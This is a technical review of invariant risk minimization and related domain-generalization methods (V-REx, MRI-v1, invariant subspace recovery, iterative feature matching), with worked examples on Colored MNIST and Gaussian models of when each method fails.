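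On the Colored MNIST numbers, the principle works as intended. IRM selects $0.5\,X_1$, whose loss, defined as half the squared error as in the paper, is 0.375 in every environment. ERM's rule gives colour about twice the weight of the digit, and its loss in the test environment is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero.

### A predictor that passes the penalty but isn't invariant

IRMv1 doesn't check the expected label in each group. It checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. Write $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ for the correlations of the two bits with the label. For a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the gradient is zero in environment $e$ when

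$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another gives $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. Either $w_2 = 0$, which leads back to the two invariant predictors, or $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and then

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These two extra solutions use colour, and they satisfy the zero-gradient condition for every value of $\beta_e$. They exist when $a^2 > \tfrac12$, which for a digit that is right more often than wrong means $\alpha$ below about 0.146. The 2019 benchmark, with $\alpha = 0.25$, is outside that range. So the problem appears when the digit becomes *more* reliable. (The derivation came from Léon Bottou, one of the four people who proposed IRM. Kamath and colleagues had first found the solutions numerically.)

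In their example, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_e$ is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments, so the digit is now the better signal in both.

| Method | Predictor | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.2$ | at 0.25 | at 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

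(The paper gives 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but its own predictor works out at 0.30.)

The scalar version depends on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is worse. Its penalty is zero because its errors cancel. In the first environment, it predicts 0.956 when both bits are positive, and the true expected label is 0.946. When the digit is positive and the colour negative, it predicts 0.294, and the true value is 0.385. It is slightly too confident on the common inputs and much too cautious on the rare ones. Scaling up all its predictions would improve the fit on the rare inputs and worsen it on the common ones by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. The same cancellation happens at $\beta_e = 0.25$, where the true values are 0.929 and 0.5.

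A classifier free to treat the two groups separately would correct both errors, but differently in each environment, which violates the original constraint. The earlier theorem that a scalar is enough still holds, but it compares a scalar only with other *linear* classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether the penalty and the training error together rule out every non-invariant predictor, and this example shows that they do not.

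Adding training environments doesn't help, because the scalar version makes the same choice with any number of them as long as every $\beta_e$ is below 0.28. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help either. As $\lambda$ grows from zero to infinity, IRMv1 moves smoothly from ERM's rule to the scalar solution, so the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33. By contrast, in the linear model with one cause and one effect, a larger $\lambda$ always brought the answer closer to the causal rule.

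All three predictors have the sign of $X_1$, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions, are right 90% of the time in every environment, and differ only in confidence. Under the logistic loss, which is more common for classification, the extra solutions require $\alpha$ below 0.077. The effect is also weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained on a version of Colored MNIST with these noise levels, using 100 random settings for each method, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test, not worse. The failure became clearer when they gave the network the greyscale picture and the colour through separate branches, and clearest when they also swapped the roles, so that colour was the invariant feature.

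### An invariant predictor that is still the wrong choice

The scalar example is a failure of the penalty, since the original IRM problem has the right solution. The same paper's earlier case, in which $0.3x_1$ and $0.3x_2$ are both truly invariant and IRM picks the wrong one, is a failure of the principle. What changes between environments there is how often $x_2$ equals zero and so carries no information. The losses are

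$$0.47 \ \text{ for } 0.3x_1, \qquad 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta \ \text{ for } 0.3x_2,$$

where $\theta$ is negative throughout training. The stakes in this particular case are small: $0.3x_2$ gains at most 0.015 in training and loses at most 0.03 elsewhere.

The stronger condition $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$ would not distinguish the two rules, because both satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the *joint* distribution of label and features to match across environments would rule out $x_2$. But no representation can meet this requirement when the proportion of positive labels differs between environments, and they consider it too strict for general use.

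They also ask when an invariance found in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a single dial controls the environment, changing only $\beta_e$ over the first quarter of its range and only $\alpha$ after that. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter cannot show that the digit will become unreliable. If instead there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities are an analytic function of the dial (one whose behaviour on a short stretch determines it everywhere), then almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors. For the scalar version, their proof requires a continuum of environments.

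### Penalties on risks and on label-conditioned outputs

Several later methods keep IRM's aim and change the quantity that has to match. Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation (V-REx) in 2021, which penalises differences in the risk itself:

$$\min_f \ \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big),$$

where the variance is across training environments and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight. The word "extrapolation" has a concrete meaning in the two-bit model. The risk of any fixed predictor is a straight-line function of $\beta_e$, so the risk at $\beta_e = 0.9$ is 14 times the risk at 0.25 minus 13 times the risk at 0.2. Ordinary reweighting of environments never uses negative weights and so cannot reach such a point. If the two training risks are equal, the line is flat and the test risk is the same.

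V-REx does repair the scalar failure. The two training risks of $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ are equal only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$, and the best predictor that meets either condition is $0.8X_1$. (This and the other calculations in this subsection were done for this report, from the models.) But the two environments are so similar that the penalty weight $\gamma$ must be nearly 60,000 to bring the coefficient on colour down to 0.01.

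Equalising risk across environments is the wrong goal when some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier linear model with one cause and one effect, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20, while using $X_2$ itself as the prediction of $Y$ has an error of 1 in both environments. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the rule based on the effect, whatever the penalty weight. The original IRM condition handles this case correctly.

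A second alternative reverses the order of conditioning. In 2022 Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, traced IRMv1's failure to the form of its constraint. Under squared error a zero gradient means

$$\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}^e[f(X)^2],$$

and both sides can change with the environment. In the scalar example they rise and fall together, so the equation holds everywhere while nothing is actually constant. Instead of IRM's expected label given the features, Huh and Baidya require the expected *output given the label* to match:

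$$\mathbb{E}^{e}[f(X) \mid Y] = \mathbb{E}^{e'}[f(X) \mid Y].$$

Huh and Baidya's practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,Y]$ be the same in all training environments. In the two-bit model this is $w_1a + w_2b_e$, so the condition holds exactly when $w_2 = 0$. For linear predictors the constraint is linear and the problem is convex, so gradient descent can reach its single solution from any starting point. IRMv1's constraint is satisfied only at isolated points, one of which is the predictor that always outputs zero, and training often ends there. They also prove that MRI-v1 removes every variant feature in a linear model if there are more environments than variant dimensions and the environments differ in enough directions.

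However, MRI-v1 requires a stronger assumption about the data, namely that the proportion of each label and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every environment. The paper states this as a limitation. MRI-v1 is a weaker form of class-conditional matching and has the same problem when the distribution of the causes changes. In the earlier linear model, it requires $(w_1 + 2w_2)\sigma^2$ to be equal for both values of $\sigma^2$, so $w_1 = -2w_2$. Any such combination is uncorrelated with $Y$, so the best remaining predictor is zero.

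The three practical methods, each with its constraint enforced exactly, give these answers:

| Method | Constraint | Two bits, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Linear model, one cause and one effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | zero gradient in each environment | $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| V-REx | equal risks | $0.8X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| MRI-v1 | equal $\mathbb{E}[f(X)Y]$ | $0.8X_1$ | 0 |

Each method fails on at least one of the two models, and which one is safe depends on whether the noise and the causes vary between environments. (Information-bottleneck penalties, which limit how much the representation retains, respond to a different problem, in which the invariant features determine the label completely.)

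Huh and Baidya ran ERM, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on the 2019 version of Colored MNIST and on a second version with less label noise. They enforced the constraints with either a penalty method or an augmented Lagrangian method. The penalty method adds the squared violations $\|c\|^2$ to the training loss, as the 2019 paper does. The augmented Lagrangian method also adds a term $\nu \cdot c$, where the multiplier $\nu$ accumulates past violations during training, so a moderate penalty weight of around 10 is enough.

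| Method | Test accuracy, 2019 version | Test loss | Test accuracy, second version | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 23% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 63% | 0.66 | 86% | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |

A model that always gives both classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and IRMv1 often collapsed to this when trained with the penalty method. The Lagrangian method largely prevented the collapse. MRI-v1 then had an advantage only in loss, not in accuracy. The two-bit model predicts this, because any rule that weights the digit more than the colour makes the same decisions as the invariant one. The absolute figures for the second version need some caution, because the stated label noise of 10% would cap accuracy at 90%, yet the reference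 model, trained on data in which colour is uninformative, reaches 94%. On two benchmarks of real photographs, neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 improved much on ERM.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The choice of $\lambda$ is hard because accuracy on the obvious validation data, pictures held out from the training environments, favours the colour shortcut. These pictures have the same link between colour and label as the training pictures, so a model that uses colour scores about 85% on them, while a perfect digit model scores 75%.

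Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by using the test environment. They trained IRMv1 with random settings and kept the settings that gave the highest worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. They did not run this search for ERM. Kamath and colleagues consider this a significant advantage for IRMv1, and instead compare the full spread of results over random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the IRMv1 model with the lowest training objective (at $\lambda = 10^6$), its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting zero. They know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

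The training schedule is also part of the method. In the 2019 experiments, training lasted 501 steps. The penalty weight stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps so that the network first learned to predict. It then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. The random search set both the timing and size of the jump. Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 with the penalty method often collapsed to zero even when they applied the penalty only late in training.

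Sampling error sets an upper limit on $\lambda$. Kamath and colleagues take three two-bit environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and mimic the error of a finite sample by changing $\alpha$ to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes in $\beta_e$. IRM finds the digit rule with the exact values, but with the perturbed ones only the zero predictor satisfies all three constraints. IRMv1 behaves almost identically on the two sets while $\lambda$ is small, but as $\lambda$ grows, its solution on the perturbed set jumps to zero. A suitable $\lambda$ should therefore grow with the amount of data, but nobody has worked out the rate for practical use.

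Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the fixed weight with a learned one. Total variation is a measure of how much a function changes over its domain, familiar from removing noise in images. In place of IRMv1's average squared gradient, the method uses the square of the average absolute gradient, and solves

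$$\min_\Phi \max_\Psi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda(\Psi, \Phi)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,]\big)^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over the classifiers associated with the environments. A second, small neural network with parameters $\Psi$ takes the feature extractor's parameters as input and outputs the weight $\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)$. Training alternates between updating $\Phi$ to lower the whole objective and updating $\Psi$ to raise the penalty.

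On simulated data whose distribution shifts over time, the learned weight raised mean accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0% with the original squared penalty, and from 87.1% to 89.4% with the total-variation penalty. Most of the gain came from the weight, since changing the penalty added only 0.4 percentage points. Tuning is still needed. The penalty is never negative, so the inner maximisation can only push $\lambda$ upwards, and how far it rises depends on the learning rates, the length of training and the bounds on $\Psi$. The convergence theorem doesn't resolve this, because it makes the steps shrink so fast that their total length is finite, and the parameters would then converge whether or not they had reached a good solution.

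A learned weight also doesn't close the gap between IRMv1 and IRM. If the classifier stays fixed at 1, the two-bit rule $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ has zero gradient in every environment, so its penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues report up to 96.7% on a dataset called Colored MNIST, but this score can't be compared with the 66.9% of 2019 because that dataset has ten digit classes and backgrounds in three colours.

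## Gaussian features with too few environments

The coloured digits have only one variant feature. A photograph has many, and some combination of them may happen to look invariant in every training environment. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski work out when this happens in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their model has a label $Y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$, invariant features $Z_1$ and variant features $Z_2$:

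$$Z_1 \mid Y \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad Z_2 \mid Y \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad X = f(Z_1, Z_2).$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the invariant features and the proportion of positive labels, $\eta$, are the same in every environment. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change. The learner sees the mixture $X$, which the function $f$ produces from the features. Because $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same input, the features can in principle be separated perfectly. Each environment supplies unlimited data.

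Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives the log-odds of a positive label:

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{2\,\mu^\top Z_1}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is a logistic regression with the same coefficients in every environment, and IRM should find it. The setting is favourable because $Z_1$ satisfies marginal matching and class-conditional matching as well as IRM's condition, so a shift in class proportions cannot make IRM fail here.

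### A direction that looks invariant

Suppose $f$ is linear. A linear representation can then pick out any direction $p$ in the variant features and report $h = p^\top Z_2$. Given the label, $h$ has mean $Y p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\|p\|^2\sigma_e^2$, so the best coefficient on it is

$$\frac{2\,p^\top\mu_e}{\|p\|^2\,\sigma_e^2}.$$

One classifier is therefore optimal in every environment if $p^\top\mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2$ for some constant $c$. Each environment gives one linear equation in $p$, which has $d_v$ unknowns, one per variant feature. If there are at most $d_v$ environments and their means are linearly independent, a solution with nonzero $c$ exists.

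Take two variant features with variance 1, and two training environments with means $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The direction $(2,1)$ has a projection of 2 on both means. The feature $h = 2Z_{2,1} + Z_{2,2}$ then has the same distribution given the label in both environments, and its best coefficient is 0.8 in both. Now add a single invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, make the two labels equally common, and test on a new environment with mean $(-1,-2)$. The projection there is $-4$. The accuracies, calculated from the model, are:

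| Features used | Mean $(1,0)$ | Mean $(0,2)$ | Mean $(-1,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| $h$ | 81% | 81% | 4% |
| Both | 91% | 91% | 33% |

All three rows satisfy the IRM constraint. IRM selects the last one because it has the lowest training error, but that predictor does worse than a coin flip in the new environment. A different penalty would not help here, because the joint distribution of $h$ and $Y$ is identical in the two training environments. The risks are therefore equal, as V-REx requires, and the class-conditional outputs match too.

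By the second half of the paper's linear theorem, if there are at most $d_v$ environments, some representation uses variant features, meets the constraint and has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. With $E$ environments, this representation can include $d_v + 1 - E$ independent variant directions, so the problem grows as $E$ falls.

The variant features alone can even predict better than the invariant ones. With balanced classes, this happens when the projection of $\mu_e$ onto the direction $p$, divided by $\sigma_e$, is larger than $\|\mu\|/\sigma$. In the example these numbers are 0.89 and 1, so $h$ predicts slightly worse than the invariant feature. If the invariant feature had a mean of 0.8, $h$ would predict better. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated random means to see how often the condition holds. When the variances were 1, the variant direction remained the better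 predictor until the number of environments reached roughly the number of variant features minus the number of invariant ones, which is about 90 environments for 100 variant and 10 invariant features.

### How many environments are enough

The first half of the theorem says that with more than $d_v$ environments, every linear representation that meets the constraint ignores the variant features, unless its classifier is zero. To see why, write the representation as $AZ_1 + BZ_2$ and suppose that the coefficients $\beta$ are optimal in every environment. The equations for the optimum rearrange to

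$$\sigma_e^2\,BB^\top\beta - 2B\mu_e = 2A\mu - \sigma^2 AA^\top\beta.$$

The right side does not depend on the environment, so the left side must also be constant across environments. If all the variances $\sigma_e^2$ are equal, then $B\mu_e$ is constant, so $B$ maps every difference between two means to zero. With $d_v + 1$ means in general position, those differences span the whole variant space, so $B = 0$.

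Adding an environment may not help if the means are not in general position. In the example, a third environment with mean $(1,1)$ rules out the direction $(2,1)$, because the projection becomes 3 and the best coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A third environment with mean $(0.5, 1)$ does not rule it out, because this mean lies halfway between the first two and its projection is still 2.

When the variances are unequal, the proof needs a second condition, which requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between at least two environments. With exactly $d_v + 1$ environments the ratio is always the same, so the condition cannot hold, and the conclusion can fail too. For example, take two environments, one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one variant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The best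 coefficient on $Z_1 + 0.414\,Z_2$ is 2.41 in both environments. Its accuracy is 90% in the first and 93% in the second, against 84% for $Z_1$, so IRM would choose it. This doesn't happen for all parameter values, and one more environment is generally enough to prevent it, but the safe number is $d_v + 2$, not $d_v + 1$ (this correction is a calculation from the model, not a result in the paper).

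Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six variant features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the variant ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to five environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed when that relation reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. With six, it sometimes found the invariant solution anyway, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. Without careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate, training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

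### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues' hope of extending the linear argument to nonlinear representations fails when $\Phi$ can be any function, as the same paper shows.

The construction relies on a property of Gaussians in many dimensions. Samples with variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions almost all lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ from their mean. A ball of radius 39 around the mean therefore contains practically all of them. Draw such a ball around every training mean $\mu_e$ and its mirror image $-\mu_e$, and define a representation as follows:

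- if $Z_2$ falls inside one of the balls, report $Z_1$ and replace $Z_2$ by zeros;
- if $Z_2$ falls outside all of them, report both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.

On top of this, use the classifier that ERM would learn. Inside the balls it acts as the optimal invariant predictor, because the variant coordinates are zero, and outside them it is ERM. For balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_v}$ with $\epsilon > 1$ and unit variances, the fraction of training data outside is at most

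$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_v \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 1.5$ and 1,000 variant dimensions, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. No realistic dataset would contain an example on which this predictor differs from the invariant one. The gradient penalty is of order $p_\epsilon^2$ times a factor that grows with $d_v$ and the size of the means.

The difference appears in a new environment. The theorem requires the new environment's mean to lie at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_v}$ from every training mean and every mirror image. All but a fraction $q = 2E\,e^{-\delta^2}/(\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta)$ of its examples then fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM predictor. With ten environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005 and the required distance is about 134. A smaller distance is enough in practice, because if the new mean is 40 from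 a training mean, its samples lie about $\sqrt{40^2 + 32^2} \approx 51$ from that training mean, well outside a ball of radius 39.

If the new environment also reverses the relation between variant features and label strongly enough, the error rate exceeds $97.5\% - q$. This bound further assumes that ERM's coefficients on the variant features point roughly in the right direction for every training environment. That is reasonable, because ERM would rely little on a shortcut that fails in some of the training environments.

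Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in the nonlinear setting IRM fundamentally doesn't improve on ERM. For trained networks that seems too strong. The theorem proves that a bad representation exists, not that gradient descent finds it. To reach it, a network would have to learn a switch at the surface of the balls, and the resulting gain in training accuracy is at most of order $p_\epsilon$, which is far too small to guide an optimiser. The theorem does establish that the IRMv1 objective cannot rule out such a solution. Whether training reaches the invariant predictor or the bad solution then depends on the architecture and the optimiser, and the theorem makes no assumptions about either.

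The paper also extends the argument to V-REx, whose penalty is just as small on this predictor. Any method that scores a model only on its training environments would fail on a very similar construction.

The theorem also needs many variant dimensions. With only one and $\epsilon = 2$, the bound allows 88% of the training data to fall outside the balls, so the theorem is uninformative about the coloured digits. The test pictures in that experiment contain the same two colours as the training pictures, and IRMv1 generalised when the relation between colour and label was reversed. The theorem is a better fit for photographs with hundreds of background properties, if those properties are at least roughly Gaussian.

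### How many examples

The results above assume unlimited data in each environment. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) find that the number of examples ERM and IRM need depends on the kind of shift.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between the full input and the label doesn't. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor. Both need a number of examples proportional to $1/\nu^2$ to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk, and the difference between them is negligible for large model classes, so there is little reason to use IRM here.

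ERM stays biased however much data it has when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that if IRM's penalty is allowed to be as large as some small value $s$, a number of examples proportional to $1/s^2$ is enough to bring the solution within $\sqrt{s}$ of the correct coefficients. Halving that distance therefore takes 16 times as much data.

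These guarantees don't reduce the number of environments. They assume a stronger version of linear general position, and for models that are polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ variables, the number of environments grows as $n^p$. With 100 variables and a quadratic model, that is of the order of 10,000 environments. The proof also excludes predictors close to zero from the search, and zero is exactly where IRMv1 often ends up in practice. (An erratum notes that an earlier proof of the linear result contained an error, since corrected, and that the main findings are unchanged.)

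Their experiments use four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. IRM and ERM performed about equally under covariate shift, and IRM did much better in the other three. But in the version where a hidden common cause links colour and label, IRM was still only slightly better than guessing, with an error of 45% against ERM's 70%.

### Recovering the invariant subspace directly

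For the linear Gaussian model there is a simpler route than solving the IRM problem. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look at the data one class at a time. If $X = AZ_1 + BZ_2$, the mean of the positive examples in environment $e$ is

$$A\mu + B\mu_e.$$

The first term is the same everywhere, so the difference between two environments' class means contains only variant directions. The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes these means, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they don't vary, projects the data onto those directions and runs ordinary logistic regression. Standard methods reach the global optimum of each step, whereas the IRM problem is non-convex.

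ISR-Mean needs $d_v + 1$ environments, in line with the count for IRM. In the example with means $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, it removes the direction of their difference, $(1,-2)$, and keeps $(2,1)$, as IRM does. Unlike IRM, it places no condition on the variances. In the earlier case with one variant feature of variance 1 and then 3, where IRM goes wrong with two environments, the class means differ between environments only in $Z_2$, so ISR-Mean correctly discards $Z_2$.

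The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariances. Within a class, the covariance of $X$ is $\sigma^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$, and subtracting one environment from another leaves

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top.$$

The directions that this matrix maps to zero are the ones free of variant features. Two environments are enough for any number of variant features, as long as the two variances differ. If they are equal, as in the example above, the matrix is zero and the algorithm learns nothing. If they are close, sampling noise can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues combine several pairs of environments in practice. On simulated data with five invariant and five variant features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two or more.

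More classes also reduce the number of environments needed. According to *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023), about $d_v/k + 1$ environments suffice with $k$ classes. This is plausible because each environment then supplies $k$ class means instead of one. With 100 variant features and ten classes, the requirement falls from 101 environments to 11. For regression, their method still needs $d_v + 1$.

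Both algorithms rely on class-conditional matching, which the Gaussian model assumes but which does not hold in general. In the earlier hospital example, ISR-Mean would discard exposure to the toxin, even though it causes the illness.

Real inputs are not linear mixtures of features either, so Wang and colleagues apply the algorithms to the last hidden layer of a trained network and replace only its final classifier. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, the ERM network was 46% accurate on the combination of hair colour and gender where it did worst. ISR-Mean raised this to 55% and ISR-Cov to 80%, though ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy from 95% to 90%. The environments were the two genders, so the environment labels identified the shortcut, which is much more information than a learner normally has.

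### Matching features in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) extends the Gaussian model by giving the variant features a general covariance matrix in each environment. Each covariance can be any matrix plus a random one, so that no two environments' covariances match by design.

IRM still needs more than $d_v$ environments. A single feature $u^\top Z_2$ with a fixed coefficient is optimal in environment $e$ when $u^\top\Sigma_e u = u^\top\mu_e$, where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance. This equation defines an ellipsoid through the origin, like the ellipses in the linear model with one cause and one effect. By a theorem from topology, the $d_v$ ellipsoids from $d_v$ environments generally meet in an even number of points. The origin is one, so there must be another, which gives a predictor that looks invariant but uses only variant features. In the example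 with means $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and unit variances, the second point is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is again the direction $(2,1)$.

The iterative algorithm avoids this by never using all environments at once:

1. Take a small group of environments, and find the largest projection of the data on which the class-conditional covariances match across the group.
2. Project the data onto it, take a fresh group of environments, and repeat.
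3. Stop when the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, and fit a classifier by ERM.

Some variant directions pass the first round by chance. But the random parts of the covariances are independent, so the same directions are unlikely to match in a new group. Each round at least halves the number of variant dimensions with high probability, and both the number of rounds and the number of environments grow only with $\log d_v$, up to further logarithmic factors. Going from 100 variant features to 10,000 would roughly double the number of environments required, whereas IRM would need 100 times as many.

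| Method | Environments needed | What it assumes in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear | $d_v + 1$, or $d_v + 2$ if variances differ | an exact solution of a non-convex problem |
| ISR-Mean | $d_v + 1$ | stable class means for the invariant features |
| ISR with $k$ classes | about $d_v/k + 1$ | class means that shift in enough directions |
| Iterative feature matching | order of $\log d_v$ | random changes in the variant covariances |
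| ISR-Cov | 2 | a change in variance for the variant features only |

Methods that use fewer environments depend more on the exact form of the data. Chen and colleagues also have an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they describe it as "extremely brittle" and impossible to extend to other settings. Wang and colleagues note that it resembles their own algorithm, ISR-Cov.

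Iterative matching beat IRM, ERM and a standard feature-matching method on simulated data with three invariant and 32 variant features. But on MNIST digits with an added row of noise as the shortcut, the matching stage alone would not have extracted features that predict the label. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the matching and the classifier together, which their theorem doesn't cover. Matching at several layers of the network worked better than matching only at the last, provided the layers became narrower.

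### When the search itself is hard

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Yibo Zhou et al., 2026) argues that even with enough environments and data, it can be impossible for a learner to find the invariant directions in a reasonable amount of time.

Their result assumes that a *sparse recovery* task is computationally hard. In this task, the label depends on the input through one hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates. The assumption is that exhaustive search can find the direction from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph, but they say they don't derive it from known results about that problem.

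Given such a task, each environment consists of independently generated examples of it with one added variant coordinate, $W = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$, where $\mu_e$ changes between environments. The hidden direction is then the invariant subspace, so any fast algorithm that recovered it would also solve the sparse task, contradicting the premise. The construction needs only two environments, and adding more doesn't make the subspace easier to recover.

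It is less clear that we learn much about shortcuts from this theorem. In the construction, the variant coordinate is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Dropping it leaves a representation that already meets IRM's constraint. Finding what predicts the label among the remaining coordinates is hard, but it would be just as hard with one environment and no shortcut. So the theorem shows that invariance doesn't make a hard prediction problem easy, which is weaker than showing that invariant and variant features are hard to separate.

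The statistical half of the paper doesn't need the premise. It measures how well an estimator $\hat V$ recovers a $k$-dimensional invariant subspace $V$ of a $d$-dimensional input, using the distance between the two projection matrices. With $n$ examples in each of $E$ environments, the best achievable error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\hat V, V)^2\big] = \Theta\!\left(\frac{k(d-k)}{nE}\right).$$

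The numerator is the number of free parameters that describe a subspace. In this formula, examples from a new environment count the same as an equal number of extra examples from existing ones, but only because the formula assumes that the environments are already diverse enough and that some regularity conditions hold.

When they aren't, diversity dominates. Zhou and colleagues measure it by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of any one variant feature, given the invariant ones. If environments differ in how strongly the label shifts the variant features, the number of examples per environment must exceed a threshold proportional to

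$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Well below the threshold, every estimator's error stays above a constant. Above the threshold, the error falls as $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$. Halving the diversity $\gamma$ quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

But $\gamma$ is computed from single coordinates, and the environments also have to differ in every variant *direction*. The means $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ differ by 2 in the second coordinate, which makes $\gamma$ large, yet they don't differ along $(2,1)$. The formula with $\gamma^2$ excludes such cases by assumption. In this model, the paper's sufficient condition for identifying the subspace is that the differences between environments span all $d-k$ variant dimensions. This requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same linear count as in the Gaussian classification model.

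In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20%, the level of chance, to 100%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These simulations don't implement the hard construction, and exhaustive search is feasible with only 4,845 possible subsets. They therefore illustrate a gap between methods but not the computational barrier.

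The paper also lists conditions under which fast methods come close to the optimal rate. One is that simple statistics, such as means or correlations, change between environments for the variant features but stay stable for the invariant ones. Subspace recovery relies on this difference. The paper suggests checking for it by computing each feature's correlation with the label in each environment and comparing the range. If the range is small for most features, data from a different kind of environment is likely to help more than further examples from the same ones.

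## Tasks in which the invariant features fix the label

In the Gaussian model, enough varied environments rule out every linear shortcut. There is another common kind of task where no number of environments does. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues describe it in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They call invariant features $\Phi^*(X)$ *fully informative* if

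$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi^*(X)$$

in every environment. Once one knows the invariant features, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. If this fails in at least one environment, the features are *partially informative*.

In the 2019 version of Colored MNIST, digit shape is only partially informative because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Colour is correlated with the labels after flipping, so it carries information about the flips that shape can't. In the first training environment, a picture of a 7 has label 1 with probability 92% if it is red and 43% if it is green. A later version has ten classes, one per digit, and no flips. Each digit has its own colour, which appears on all its pictures in one training environment, on about 90% in the other, and only by chance in the test environment. Shape is fully informative in this version because the digit determines the label. Ahuja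 and colleagues expect most human-labelled datasets to be like this, because an annotator labelling a picture of a cow looks at the cow and not the grass, unless the cow is blurred.

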